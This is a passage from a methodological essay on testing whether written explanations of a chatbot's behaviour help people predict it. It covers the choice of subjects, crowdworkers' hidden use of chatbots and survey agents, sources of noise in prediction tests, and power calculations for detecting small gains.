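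*Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) also found, in a study of 20 people, that novices rated a set of explanations as useful and trustworthy, while experts were more critical, particularly about whether the explanations were complete. This is another reason not to use ratings instead of predictions when the subjects are novices.

The format of an explanation can also matter more to one group. *Evaluating graph-based explanations for AI-based recommender systems* (2024) compared text with graphs and found that experts had better objective understanding with text, but found no such difference among non-experts. If one explainer produced both formats, rewards from expert subjects would be higher for text, while rewards from non-experts would not clearly differ between the two.

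Most of these studies are small, and they measure different things. They give us good reason to expect that experts and novices will disagree about some explanations, but we can't use them to predict how often or how much the two groups would disagree about written explanations of a current language model.

### When a language model answers for the subject

A subject can paste the explanation and the item into a chatbot and submit the chatbot's prediction. The test then measures whether the explanation helps the chatbot, but the experimenter still pays for a human subject.

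Chatbot answers could make the measured gain from an explanation too high or too low. Suppose an explanation raises people's accuracy from 60% to 65% and a chatbot's accuracy by 15 points. If chatbots supply 40% of the answers in both arms, the measured gain is 9 points instead of 5. If the explanation doesn't change the chatbot's accuracy, the measured gain is only 3 points. When chatbots supply 1% of the answers, the measured gain stays between 4.9 and 5.1 points.

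Estimates of how often crowdworkers use language models to do their tasks vary widely. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that 33–46% of MTurk workers used one to summarise a scientific abstract. Because that task is tedious to do by hand and easy to give to a chatbot, workers probably use one more often for it than they would for a series of yes/no questions.

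*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) has the most direct evidence about AI use in ordinary studies. The researchers matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers to 712,930 submissions in more than 127,000 studies. Although 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, it had contributed to only 1.0% of the submissions, with no detectable rise between December 2022 and February 2026.

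That figure leaves out other chatbots, which most of these workers also used. But everyone in the sample used ChatGPT at least weekly, which probably makes the estimate higher than it would be for Prolific as a whole. Sehgal and colleagues say they can't tell which bias is larger.

About half of the affected submissions in their study involved choices, ratings or exact answers, so a yes/no format doesn't prevent the problem. Just 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the affected submissions. If one of those workers supplied all ten answers for an explanation, its score would be a chatbot's score, even if the average over the whole panel looked fine. Spreading each explanation's answers over several subjects limits how much one such worker can affect its score.

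Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and MTurk in the summer of 2025, paying $15 an hour. They flagged subjects who repeatedly copied and pasted or who admitted using AI. This group made up 8% of the 50 Prolific subjects and 83.7% of the 49 MTurk subjects. They could not independently confirm which answers came from a language model, and some of the MTurk admissions may have come from people who clicked at random.

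Copying and pasting alone is weak evidence that a subject used a language model. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a Prolific pilot in which 45% of subjects tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question. Xu and Malkin counted only repeated copy or paste events because nearly 31% of all the responses in their main conditions contained at least one. Researchers' impressions are no more precise. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 surveyed researchers who had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers said they had seen answers written by a language model, and the more experienced researchers reported it more often.

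### Agents that take the whole test

An AI agent can also complete a survey with no person involved. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an agent that passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. He concluded that researchers can no longer assume a coherent response comes from a human.

In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that completing one survey is much easier than keeping up a false identity on a panel that tracks its members' devices and behaviour over time. Westwood didn't test this. One of the critics works for Prolific and another used to advise it, so they have an interest in the answer, but the distinction seems right to me.

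The 2026 measurements suggest AI agents are still uncommon on the better panels. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, a study funded by Prolific flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 providers, and around 16% of 400 responses from MTurk. Westwood pointed out that outsiders can't verify these results because Prolific hasn't given them its detection tool.

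Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, published their materials and tested 211 people in person to see how often real humans fail the checks for AI agents. Using the five checks that worked best, they flagged 2.4% of the people tested in person, 6.0% of subjects on Prolific, 11.8% on Cint and 41.0% on MTurk. Prolific's rate is only 3.6 percentage points above the in-person rate, and some of that difference may come from people who pasted text or looked up answers. MTurk stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026, so most new projects can't use it.

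The Cint figure also suggests that agents explain only a small part of a loss like the 46% in the film study. Inattentive people and people who shouldn't be in the sample are probably larger problems. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes people abroad with little English who fill in surveys for money and whose answers look like a bot's. Subjects who can't read an explanation can't benefit from it, so they push every measured gain towards zero.

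### What countermeasures achieve

The simplest countermeasure is to ask people not to use AI. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) tested such requests on 720 Prolific workers summarising an abstract. The study combined three levels of request with three levels of obstacle to using a language model, and estimated use with a trained classifier.

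| Request | No obstacle | Text shown as an image | Copy and paste disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

A direct request together with either obstacle cut the estimated use by a little over 40%, while the indirect request, which asked workers to use their own words, had no significant effect on it. But among summaries that appeared to be human, those written after a direct request kept fewer of the abstract's essential keywords. The image obstacle has probably weakened since 2023, because current chatbots can read a screenshot.

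Xu and Malkin found no suspected AI use among 50 Prolific subjects who had agreed to avoid it, compared with 8% without the request. The difference was only four people and was not statistically significant. When they disabled copying and pasting on MTurk, suspected use fell to at least 27.5%, but about 29% of the responses were then low in quality, such as "yes" in reply to an open question. People who don't want to do the task may do it badly when they can't easily use a chatbot, which in a prediction test means guessing.

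Some of the usual quality checks fail too. Subjects whom Xu and Malkin suspected of using a language model took no less time than the others, so a minimum completion time wouldn't catch them. Self-reports miss many cases, since only 11 of the 31 workers caught by the most reliable signs in Veselovsky and colleagues' experiment admitted using one. The risk of losing payment is no deterrent either, since researchers approved 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues identified. The instructions had explicitly prohibited AI for 60 of those submissions, and all 60 workers were paid.

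AI use is harder to detect when subjects give only yes/no predictions. The most effective check in Zhang and colleagues' survey examined how people typed, but a subject who only clicks "comply" or "decline" types nothing. Prolific's detector for AI-assisted answers also covers only open-ended questions. An experimenter can occasionally ask subjects to type a reason for their prediction. If this takes 30 seconds and happens once every ten items, it adds an average of 3 seconds per item to the 45 in the crowdworker example, or about 7% to the cost.

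Fully automated agents may be easier to stop than people who use a chatbot in another window. Xu and Malkin tested three commercial browser agents in February 2026 on a survey with instructions not to use AI. Google's and Anthropic's agents refused every time, while Perplexity's completed 7 of 30 attempts. Zhang and colleagues found that agents built by outside experts to evade detection still failed the checks, unless the builder knew exactly what the checks were. An agent built with that knowledge was never caught, but it cost $6.23 per survey to earn $1. Reusing the same checks for months makes them easier to learn, and a training run that collects answers continuously would be especially vulnerable.

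Removing the worst workers may help more than any single check. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, excluding the worst 5% of workers reduced the affected share from 1.0% to 0.4%. They could identify those workers only from private chat histories, so an ordinary experimenter would have to combine weaker signs over many sessions. A project that needs answers for months could do this by keeping a pool of subjects who have repeatedly passed its checks.

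Supervised students avoid most of these problems and, on the assumptions above, cost 5 cents more per answer than good crowdworkers. They seem the better choice for small tests where each answer matters, such as checking whether to trust crowdworkers' answers.

### Choosing subjects means choosing an objective

Suppose the explainer can describe the chatbot's refusals in two ways. A plain description raises accuracy at predicting them from 60% to 66% for both novices and experts. A more exact, technical description raises experts to 70% but novices only to 62%. An explainer rewarded for novices' accuracy will learn to write the plain description, and one rewarded for experts' accuracy will learn to write the technical one. Either result is fine if the explainer's future readers resemble the subjects used to reward it.

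If a description is for the chatbot's ordinary users, crowdworkers are therefore both suitable and cheap, though a panel may still differ from the users in age, language or familiarity with AI. If it is for engineers looking for faults in a model, experts are more suitable but cost more. For $24, you can get 100 answers from crowdworkers but only 18 from experts, which raises the standard error from about 5 points to more than 11.

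Crowdworkers could replace the engineers if both groups rank explanations in the same order, even if the engineers score higher on all of them, because training depends on the ranking within each set of candidate explanations. But Feng and Boyd-Graber's two groups differed on which aid was best. More answers from novices would have shown more precisely which aid was best for novices, but not which was best for experts. Before training an explainer for experts on crowdworkers' scores, an experimenter should have both groups predict from the same small set of explanations and check whether the same ones score highest in both groups.

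## How subjects, items and practice add noise

Two equally good explanations can get very different scores. One may go to better subjects, come with easier items, or appear late in a session, when its readers have already worked out how the target model behaves. A learning algorithm uses only the scores, so it will reward these effects as if they were differences in quality. Good test design can remove some of these effects, but others shrink only with more subjects or items.

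### A model of one answer

A mixed-effects model separates these influences. It combines fixed effects, such as the average effect of an explanation, with random effects that depend on which subjects and items happen to be in the test. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, set out the general form for experiments in which a sample of people responds to a sample of items. For answers that are right or wrong, the usual version predicts the log-odds of a correct answer, which is the logarithm of the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong. For subject *i* and item *j*,

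log-odds = β₀ + β₁*c* + *u*ᵢ + *v*ᵢ*c* + *w*ⱼ + *z*ⱼ*c* + λ*t*.

Here *c* is +½ with the explanation and −½ without it, *t* is the answer's position in the session, and β₀ sets the overall accuracy. An explanation that takes a typical subject from 60% to 65% accuracy raises the log-odds of a correct answer from 0.41 to 0.62, so β₁ is about 0.21. The table illustrates the terms using the description of when a chatbot declines requests.

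| Term | Example | Does it cancel in the gain? |
|---|---|---|
| Condition, β₁*c* | The description raises average accuracy from 60% to 65% | No, the test is meant to measure it |
| Subject, *u*ᵢ | Someone who uses chatbots daily predicts well with or without the description | Yes, if the same subject answers with and without it |
| Subject by condition, *v*ᵢ*c* | A careful reader gains 12 points and a hasty one gains nothing | No |
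| Item, *w*ⱼ | Nearly everyone predicts that the chatbot will decline to help build a bomb | Yes, if the same item appears with and without the description |
| Item by condition, *z*ⱼ*c* | "It declines medical questions" helps with a request about drug doses but not with one about phishing | No |
| Trial number, λ*t* | Subjects predict better on their thirtieth item than on their third | Only if both kinds of answer come equally early on average |
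| Chance | A subject with a 60% probability of being right still gets many items wrong | No |

The formula gives the probability that an answer is right, and chance determines whether each answer is actually right or wrong, so the formula has no separate term for chance. Judd and colleagues' full model also allows particular subjects to do unusually well on particular items, but an experimenter who collects one answer from each subject on each item can't separate this from chance.

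Chance is the largest source of noise in a single answer. In the running case, an answer scored 1 or 0 has a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, which is a standard deviation of 49 points. Every extra answer reduces the effect of chance on the average, but the subject term shrinks only with more subjects and the item term only with more items.

Hase and Bansal's published confidence intervals show roughly how much of the noise from differences in skill and difficulty cancels when the same subjects predict the same items before and after they see explanations. Subjects gave 1,144 answers on movie reviews before the explanations. The 95% confidence interval for their average accuracy was ±7.1 points, whereas independent answers would have given about ±2.8, so the variance was more than six times what independence would give. The ratio was almost the same for personal data. For the gains in accuracy,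 the ratio was only 0.9 to 2.2, depending on the method and dataset, so most of this noise had cancelled. These ratios are approximate because the experiment was small.

### Several answers from one subject

If each subject is in only one arm, differences in skill between subjects add noise to the comparison between arms. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variance in answers that comes from stable differences between subjects. It equals the correlation between two answers from the same subject. In the running case, a ρ of 0.05 means that subjects' true accuracies have a standard deviation of about 11 points, so roughly two-thirds of subjects fall between 49% and 71%.

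Suppose that a subject gives *m* answers, each with variance σ². The variance of their sum contains σ² once for each answer and ρσ² once for each ordered pair of different answers, of which there are *m*(*m* − 1). Dividing by *m*² gives the variance of the subject's average:

(σ²/*m*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ].

Independent answers would give a variance of σ²/*m*, so the factor in square brackets is the design effect. With 10 answers per subject and a ρ of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45, so the experimenter needs 145 answers to match the precision of 100 independent ones.

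This changes the economics of long sessions. A 40-item session costs 24 cents per usable answer and a 10-item session 48 cents, but the design effect for 40 items is 2.95. Information worth one independent answer therefore costs about 70 cents in either case. The cheapest session lies in between, at

*m* = √[(*T*/*s*) × (1 − ρ)/ρ],

where *T* is the preparation time and *s* the time per item. With 10 minutes of preparation and 30 seconds per item, this gives about 20 items, and the price falls to 62 cents.

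The intraclass correlation of 0.05 is an assumption. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), an analysis of experiments on language technology, notes that published papers rarely report how much workers differ. *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026) reports an intraclass correlation of about 0.08 among 100 people who each rated the quality of about 17 short case descriptions. Ratings depend on how strict a person is as well as on skill, so the correlation for predictions could be lower or higher. At 0.08, the design effect for 10 answers would be 1.72 instead of 1.45. A pilot in which each subject answers ten or more items would give a better estimate.

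In a within-subject design, each subject answers half the items with the explanation and half without, so the correlation between a subject's answers reduces noise instead of adding it. If the explanation helps everyone equally, the factor in the formula falls from 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ to 1 − ρ. With 10 answers per subject, it falls from 1.45 to 0.95, so the same precision takes about a third fewer answers. If the gain varies between subjects with a standard deviation of 10 points, it takes about a quarter fewer.

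Some evidence suggests that gains from explanations vary between people. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), AI-written explanations of charts raised people's ratings of their own understanding and trust on average, but a substantial minority's ratings stayed the same or fell. A statistical model that let the effect differ between participants fitted the ratings much better than one that didn't. But *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (2020), which analysed whether people answered questions about an automated planner correctly, found that adding terms for this variation made no significant difference. Neither experiment measured people's predictions of a language model's behaviour. If the effect does vary between participants and the analysis leaves this variation out, the reported standard errors will be too small.

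### Why more subjects can't replace items

The items in a test are a sample too. Suppose the description's gain averages 5 points over all the requests the chatbot might receive, but varies between requests with a standard deviation of 10 points. The average gain over a sample of 16 requests then typically differs from 5 by 10/√16 = 2.5 points. Recruiting more subjects gives a more precise measurement of the gain on those 16 requests, but doesn't bring that gain closer to 5.

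With *n* subjects in each arm who all answer the same *q* items, the variance of the measured gain is approximately

2σ²(subjects)/*n* + 2σ²(chance)/(*nq*) + σ²(gain between items)/*q*.

Only the first two parts fall as *n* grows. The table uses a ρ of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 10 points between items. In its last row, the experimenter divides 160 items into ten sets of 16 and gives each set to ten subjects in each arm.

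| Subjects per arm | Different items | Total answers | Standard error of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 | 320 | 7.7 points |
| 100 | 16 | 3,200 | 3.4 points |
| 1,000 | 16 | 32,000 | 2.6 points |
| 100 | 160 | 3,200 | 2.4 points |

Using ten times as many items improves precision slightly more here than using ten times as many subjects, and the extra items cost almost nothing if a language model writes the requests.

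Psychologists have often made the mistake of adding subjects without adding items. Judd and colleagues cite a review of research on judging deception in which the average study had 80 participants and only 12 targets (the items participants responded to). They show that when targets are few or vary a lot, a study's power may level off far below 100% however many people take part. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) shows that analyses can be substantially biased if they ignore variation between subjects or between items. A researcher who averages each subject's answers and then compares the averages ignores variation between items, and may report a significant gain that disappears with other items.

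Giving every subject different items is most efficient, but it can require an impractical number of items. Judd and colleagues describe a study in which 30 subjects each give 15 responses. It needs 15 items if all subjects respond to the same ones, and 450 if each subject gets different ones. A compromise is to split the subjects into three groups of ten and give each group its own 15 items, for a total of 45.

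Differences between items are large in the few studies that report them. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) tested explanations with crowdworkers and estimated each person's ability and each item's easiness. The lower end of the confidence interval for the standard deviation of item easiness was 0.59, which is still larger than all but two of the average effects in the model. If that figure is in log-odds, as is usual for such models, accuracy of 60% on an average item would rise to 73% on an item one standard deviation easier.

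*Towards Relatable Explainable AI with the Perceptual Process* (2021) reports an experiment in which people given different kinds of AI explanation labelled the emotion in voice clips. Its F statistics, which compare the variation associated with each factor to the unexplained variation, were 67.1 for the clip, 50.0 for the person's unaided skill and 4.2 for the type of explanation. F statistics also depend on the size and layout of an experiment, so they are not estimates of variance, but the type of explanation clearly mattered much less than who answered and which clip they heard.

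These figures concern difficulty, which cancels when both arms get the same items. The gain also varies between items, and that variation doesn't cancel. In Shu and colleagues' text-detection experiment, the explainer trained on human decisions beat the one trained on an AI judge's preferences by an estimated 9 points on human-written posts and 16 points on AI-written ones. Testing on only one kind of post would have made the estimate of the overall difference wrong by several points.

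For a training reward, it seems best to test all the candidate explanations in a group on the same items and draw new items for the next group. Sharing items within a group keeps differences in item difficulty from affecting the ranking. If the experimenter used the same 16 items throughout training, the explainer would learn to write whatever helps with those 16, and the error would point in the same direction at every update. With new items for each group, the errors partly cancel. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* similarly recommends using new but comparable items, and often more of them, when repeating a published experiment.

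### Practice, carry-over and fatigue

Subjects get better at a test as they take it, which can distort the reward even in a large test. At first they are still learning where to look on the screen and what the question means, so they do better with the explanations they read later. Suppose each subject reads four equally good explanations, always in the same order, and practice adds 2 points each time, giving scores of 65%, 67%, 69% and 71%. After the algorithm subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, the rewards are −1.3, −0.4, +0.4 and +1.3. Training would then reinforce the fourth explanation only because it came last. Adding subjects would reduce the random noise but not this bias.

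A score based on speed is probably even more vulnerable to practice. *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior* (Lage, Ross and colleagues, 2018) scores a model by how long people take to predict its output, and practice with the screen is likely to shorten that time.

Subjects who see the chatbot's real response after each prediction learn about the chatbot from that feedback. By the thirtieth request, they may have learned most of what they could have learned from the description. The description's measured gain then shrinks towards zero, because the control arm has learned the same thing without it. The improvement among Colin and colleagues' control subjects, who learned only from the model's outputs, was larger than most of the gains that Hase and Bansal measured.

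Carry-over from one explanation to the next is harder to deal with. For example, the first description might correctly state that the chatbot declines requests to imitate a living person, while the second says only that it "avoids harmful content". Subjects who remember the first will use it on the second description's items, which raises the vague description's score. A false description lowers the score of whatever follows it.

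Tired subjects read less carefully, which penalises explanations that come late in a test, but there is little evidence that accuracy declines. Trial number had no significant effect on accuracy in the voice-clip study, and in Shu and colleagues' final experiment accuracy rose by 0.009 log-odds per answer, or about 2 percentage points over ten answers. But their earlier volunteers could stop whenever they liked, and under that rule many tired subjects would leave before they did badly. Paid subjects who must finish 40 items may behave differently.

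Regression to the mean can look like learning. It is the tendency of an unusually high or low score to be followed by one closer to the average. On a 16-item test, the score of a subject whose true accuracy is 60% has a standard error of about 12 points. If the reward is the change in the subject's score, and this subject happens to get 48% before reading the explanation, a useless explanation will probably earn about 12 points. These errors average out over many randomly chosen subjects, but if the experimenter gives explanations only to those who did badly at first, every explanation will seem to help.

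Hase and Bansal checked whether regression to the mean could explain their gains, since subjects who score low by chance tend to score higher on a second test. The largest gain in each dataset and type of test came from subjects whose accuracy before the explanations was above the overall average, or at most 1.15 points below it. They also estimated this initial accuracy with a model that pulls unusually low averages towards the overall one. For a training reward, the simplest protection against this effect is to subtract the control group's average from each subject's final score, instead of subtracting the subject's own earlier score.

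### What the remedies cost

The costs in this table start from the 24 cents per usable answer of a 40-item crowdworker session.

| Remedy | What it deals with | What remains | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh subjects for each explanation | Carry-over between explanations | Differences in skill between subjects | 48 cents per answer with 10 items each |
| Counterbalanced order | Average practice and fatigue | Unequal carry-over | No extra answers, but a more complicated schedule |
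| No feedback | Learning the target model from its outputs | Practice with the task and carry-over | No extra payment, but possibly less motivated subjects |
| Trial-number term in the analysis | A steady rise or fall in accuracy | Changes that differ between subjects or explanations | None, if the order already varies |
| Calibration items | Changes of any shape that most subjects share | Carry-over from a particular explanation | 30 cents per scored answer if they make up a fifth of the items |

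Counterbalancing gives different subjects the conditions in different orders, so that each condition comes early as often as late. This works well for practice effects but fails when one condition teaches more than the other. Suppose an explanation has a true gain of 6 points, practice adds 2 points to whatever comes second, and people who have read the explanation keep 4 of the 6 points on later items without it. Subjects who start without the explanation score 60% and then 68%, an apparent gain of 8 points, while those who start with it score 66% both times, an apparent gain of zero. The average gain is 4 points. Counterbalancing has removed the practice effect, but the estimate is still a third too low because people remembered the explanation.

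Adding a trial-number term to the analysis has a similar weakness. If every subject reads the explanations in the same order, the analysis can't separate the effect of the fourth explanation from the effect of being fourth. The order therefore has to vary between subjects. Randomizing it already prevents systematic bias, so the term mainly improves precision.

Calibration items are requests without explanations that the experimenter spreads through the session. Rising accuracy on them reveals practice or carry-over. Eight items are too few to correct one person's score, because the standard error is 17 points. But a training run would quickly reach 1,000 subjects, whose 8,000 answers would be enough to measure the average change between the first and second half of the session with a standard error of about 1 point.

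The choice between within-subject and between-subject designs depends mainly on what the explanations describe. Candidate descriptions of the same chatbot all concern the same rule, and someone who has read one can't forget it before reading the next. Each subject should therefore read only one candidate. Different subjects can still answer the same items, so that differences in item difficulty don't affect the comparison. The extra cost is moderate because sessions of about 20 items are the cheapest anyway when differences in skill between subjects don't cancel out.

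Testing is more efficient when each explanation covers a single decision. A subject can read an explanation of one decision, predict the chatbot's response to a few edited requests, and move on to an unrelated decision. Randomly assigning the candidate explanations for each decision lets the experimenter estimate each subject's skill from the whole session and adjust for it. Subjects still gradually learn how the chatbot behaves in general, and this carries over to later decisions. The experimenter can limit the carry-over by withholding feedback and measure the rest with calibration items.

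## How many answers it takes to detect a small gain

Before collecting answers, an experimenter can use a power analysis to calculate how many the test needs. The experimenter chooses the smallest gain worth detecting, an acceptable risk of a false positive, and the power, which is the probability of detecting that gain if it exists. The calculation often shows that the planned test is too small or that an adequate one costs too much.

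### The formula for two separate groups

Suppose one group of subjects predicts the chatbot's responses with the description and another group predicts them without it. The number of answers required from each group is

*n* = [*z*(α/2) + *z*(β)]² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / gain².

Here *p*₁ is the true accuracy without the description, and *p*₂ is the true accuracy with it. The gain is *p*₂ − *p*₁, written as a proportion, so 5 points is 0.05. The probability of a false positive when the description has no effect is α, usually 5%. The corresponding *z*(α/2) is 1.96, so the measured gain must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as significant. The formula halves α because chance can push the measured gain in either direction. The probability of missing a true gain is β. At 80% power, β is 20% and *z*(β) is 0.84.

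The formula adds the two *z* values because the first sets the significance threshold and the second sets how far above it the true gain must be. If the true gain were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the measured gain would fall below the threshold half the time, so the power would be only 50%. For 80% power, the true gain must be 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, or 2.8 in total. A single right-or-wrong answer has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), so dividing the second bracket by *n* and taking the square root gives the standard error of the gain. Setting the gain equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for *n* gives the formula.

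For a gain from 60% to 65%, the first bracket squared is 7.85 and the second is 0.24 + 0.2275 = 0.4675. Dividing their product by 0.0025 gives about 1,470 answers per arm. The table shows the results for other gains. The counts are for independent answers, and the costs are based on 62 cents per answer, which is what each independent answer costs in a 20-item crowdworker session after allowing for the design effect.

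| True gain | Answers per arm | Total answers | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 80 | 160 | $100 |
| 10 points | 350 | 700 | $430 |
| 5 points | 1,470 | 2,940 | $1,820 |
| 2 points | 9,300 | 18,600 | $11,500 |
| 1 point | 37,500 | 75,000 | $46,500 |

The formula divides by the gain squared, so detecting a gain half as large takes about four times as many answers, and one a tenth as large takes about a hundred times as many. In the table, a 1-point gain takes 106 times as many answers as a 10-point gain. The ratio is above 100 because answers vary slightly more at 61% accuracy than at 70%, which is further from 50%.

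The other choices matter much less than the size of the gain. Raising the power to 90% takes about a third more answers. Comparing five methods with a control, using the Bonferroni correction, takes about 50% more. These numbers apply only if the experimenter fixes the sample size in advance. Stopping as soon as a result becomes significant produces extra false positives unless the test is designed for it.

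Multiplying a finished experiment's standard error by 2.8 also gives the smallest gain it had 80% power to detect. Hase and Bansal's confidence intervals imply that this was between about 11 and 19 points, depending on the method and dataset. For Hong and Roth's study of GPT-4's explanations, it was at least 7 points. Neither experiment could reliably have detected a gain of 2 to 5 points.

The formula can be badly wrong when answers are correlated or a test has few items. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* recommends simulation in such cases. The experimenter assumes a true gain and writes a program that generates artificial answers using random numbers, not a language model. The answers vary between subjects and items as much as those in the real test are likely to. The program generates thousands of such datasets and runs the planned statistical test on each. The power is the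 share of datasets in which the statistical test finds a significant gain in the right direction.

For a simple design, the standard error gives the same information. If 100 subjects in each arm all answer the same 16 items, each arm has 1,600 answers. If those answers were independent, the test would have 83% power to detect a 5-point gain. With the variation between subjects and items assumed in the previous section, the standard error is 3.4 points and the power is only 31%. Spreading the same number of answers over 160 items raises the power to 55%.

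### What paired answers save

If each subject predicts the same item with and without the explanation, the two answers form a pair. A pair shows a difference only when one answer is right and the other wrong. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired right-or-wrong answers, uses only these discordant pairs.

Suppose that 100 pairs turn out as follows. Subjects are right both times in 55 pairs and wrong both times in 30. In 10 pairs the explanation turns a wrong answer into a right one, and in 5 it does the reverse. Accuracy rises from 60% to 65%, and 15% of the pairs are discordant. If *D* is the discordant share, the number of pairs required is approximately

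pairs = [*z*(α/2) + *z*(β)]² × *D* / gain².

This is the earlier formula with *D* in place of the second bracket. It slightly overstates the number of pairs needed when the gain is large. In the example, it gives 7.85 × 0.15 / 0.0025, or about 470 pairs. That is 940 answers, compared with 2,940 with separate groups.

| True gain | Separate groups, answers per arm | Pairs if 30% are discordant | Pairs if 15% are discordant |
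|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 350 | 240 | 120 |
| 5 points | 1,470 | 940 | 470 |
| 2 points | 9,300 | 5,900 | 2,900 |
| 1 point | 37,500 | 23,500 | 11,800 |

How much pairing reduces the number of answers needed depends on how consistently people answer. If a subject's two answers to the same item were independent, 47% of pairs would be discordant for a gain of 5 points, and pairing would not reduce the number at all. Hase and Bansal's subjects answered the same items twice, but their gains still varied about as much as they would with independent answers, or more, so pairing would reduce the table's figures for separate groups little or not at all. A pilot test is the only good way to estimate *D* for a new task.

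Memory can also make pairing look better than it is. Subjects who recognise an item may repeat their earlier answer without thinking about the explanation. If they did this for half the items, the discordant share and the measured gain would both fall by half. Because the formula divides by the gain squared, the number of pairs needed would double.

Pairing answers from different subjects to the same item avoids the memory problem but barely reduces the number of answers needed. If differences in item difficulty make accuracy vary with a standard deviation of 14 points, pairing lowers the discordant share from 47% to 43% and the number of answers by about 8%. A large reduction requires the same person to answer the same item twice, which is hard to arrange because a subject who has read a description can't forget it.

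Computer models are easier to compare in pairs. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* gives the example of two classifiers that differ by 2 points in accuracy and agree on 90% of items. A test with 500 items has about 25% power to detect the difference, and one with 2,000 has nearly 80%. If 10% of pairs are discordant, the formula above also gives about 2,000 items.

### Wrong signs and exaggerated gains

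A small test will usually miss a small gain, and its significant results are unreliable. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, describe two ways they can mislead. A Type S error is a significant result with the wrong sign, for example when a helpful explanation appears to lower accuracy. A Type M error is a significant result that gets the size of the effect wrong, almost always by overstating it when power is low.

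One of their examples is a published difference of 17 percentage points in voting preferences between women at different points in the menstrual cycle. They calculated a standard error of 8.1 points from its p-value. Other research on voters suggested that a true difference of 2 points was near the upper end of what was plausible. If the difference was 2 points, the study had 6% power. A significant result from such a study would have the wrong sign 24% of the time and would be 9.7 times too large on average.

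In the running case, a prediction test with about 72 answers per arm has the same standard error, so a measured gain must be at least 16 points to be significant. If the true gain is 2 points, any significant gain is at least eight times the true gain. The table shows how these errors shrink for this true gain as the number of answers increases.

| Answers per arm | Smallest significant gain | Power | Significant results with the wrong sign | Average exaggeration |
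|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 15.9 points | 6% | 24% | 9.7 times |
| 350 | 7.2 points | 8% | 7% | 4.4 times |
| 1,470 | 3.5 points | 20% | 0.5% | 2.3 times |
| 9,300 | 1.4 points | 80% | Almost none | 1.1 times |

According to Gelman and Carlin, exaggerated estimates become a problem when power is below 50%, and estimates with the wrong sign when it is below 10%.

Hase and Bansal's gain of 11.3 points for LIME on personal data could be an exaggeration of this kind. Its confidence interval implies a standard error of about 4.5 points. If the true gain were 3 points, an experiment with that precision would find a significant gain about 10% of the time, and those significant gains would average about 11 points. The true gain could still be 11 points, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two possibilities.

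Planning a follow-up experiment around the published figure would therefore be a mistake. In the running case, detecting a gain of 11.3 points takes fewer than 280 answers per arm. If the true gain were 3 points, a test of that size would have about 11% power and would probably appear to refute the original result. Gelman and Carlin recommend basing the assumed effect on evidence from outside the study and trying a range of plausible values. For written explanations, the published gains are few and small, so it seems wise to include 2 points in that range.

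Some statisticians doubt that Type S and Type M errors are useful for planning. Lakens and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, argue that researchers should instead test whether an effect exceeds some minimum size. To warn against exaggerated estimates, they prefer measures such as the critical effect size, the smallest effect that would be significant (second column of the table). They still consider the two concepts useful for teaching and for discussing studies that didn't follow good research practices.

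Requiring a minimum gain makes sense for explanations, since a gain of a tenth of a point would rarely be worth paying for, but it makes the test more expensive. If the true gain is 5 points and the experimenter wants to show that it exceeds 2, the test has to detect a difference of 3 points, which takes about 4,100 answers per arm instead of 1,470.

### Power in published human evaluations

Researchers who evaluate language systems with human subjects have rarely done these calculations. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* examined 97 human-evaluation experiments from EMNLP 2019, a large conference on language processing. Only 24% of the experiments reported any significance test. Only one of all the papers surveyed included a power analysis, and it gave too little detail to determine the method.

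They also looked more closely at experiments in which people rated texts on a scale. Of these, 69% used 100 or fewer items, and 57% collected three ratings per item. The number of ratings per item was missing from 34% of the experiments.

The researchers estimated the variation between raters and between items from several large datasets, then ran simulations to find out what differences such experiments could detect. In the high-variance setting, which was typical of most of the datasets, three raters and 100 items gave adequate power only for differences of at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.8 points on a five-point scale. In the low-variance setting, detecting a difference of 0.05 took ten or more ratings for each of 100 items.

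These are ratings, so the results don't transfer directly to prediction tests. But a prediction test with three subjects and 100 items would also give 300 answers per arm. In the running case, the smallest gain that 300 answers per arm can detect is about 11 points, even if all the answers are independent.

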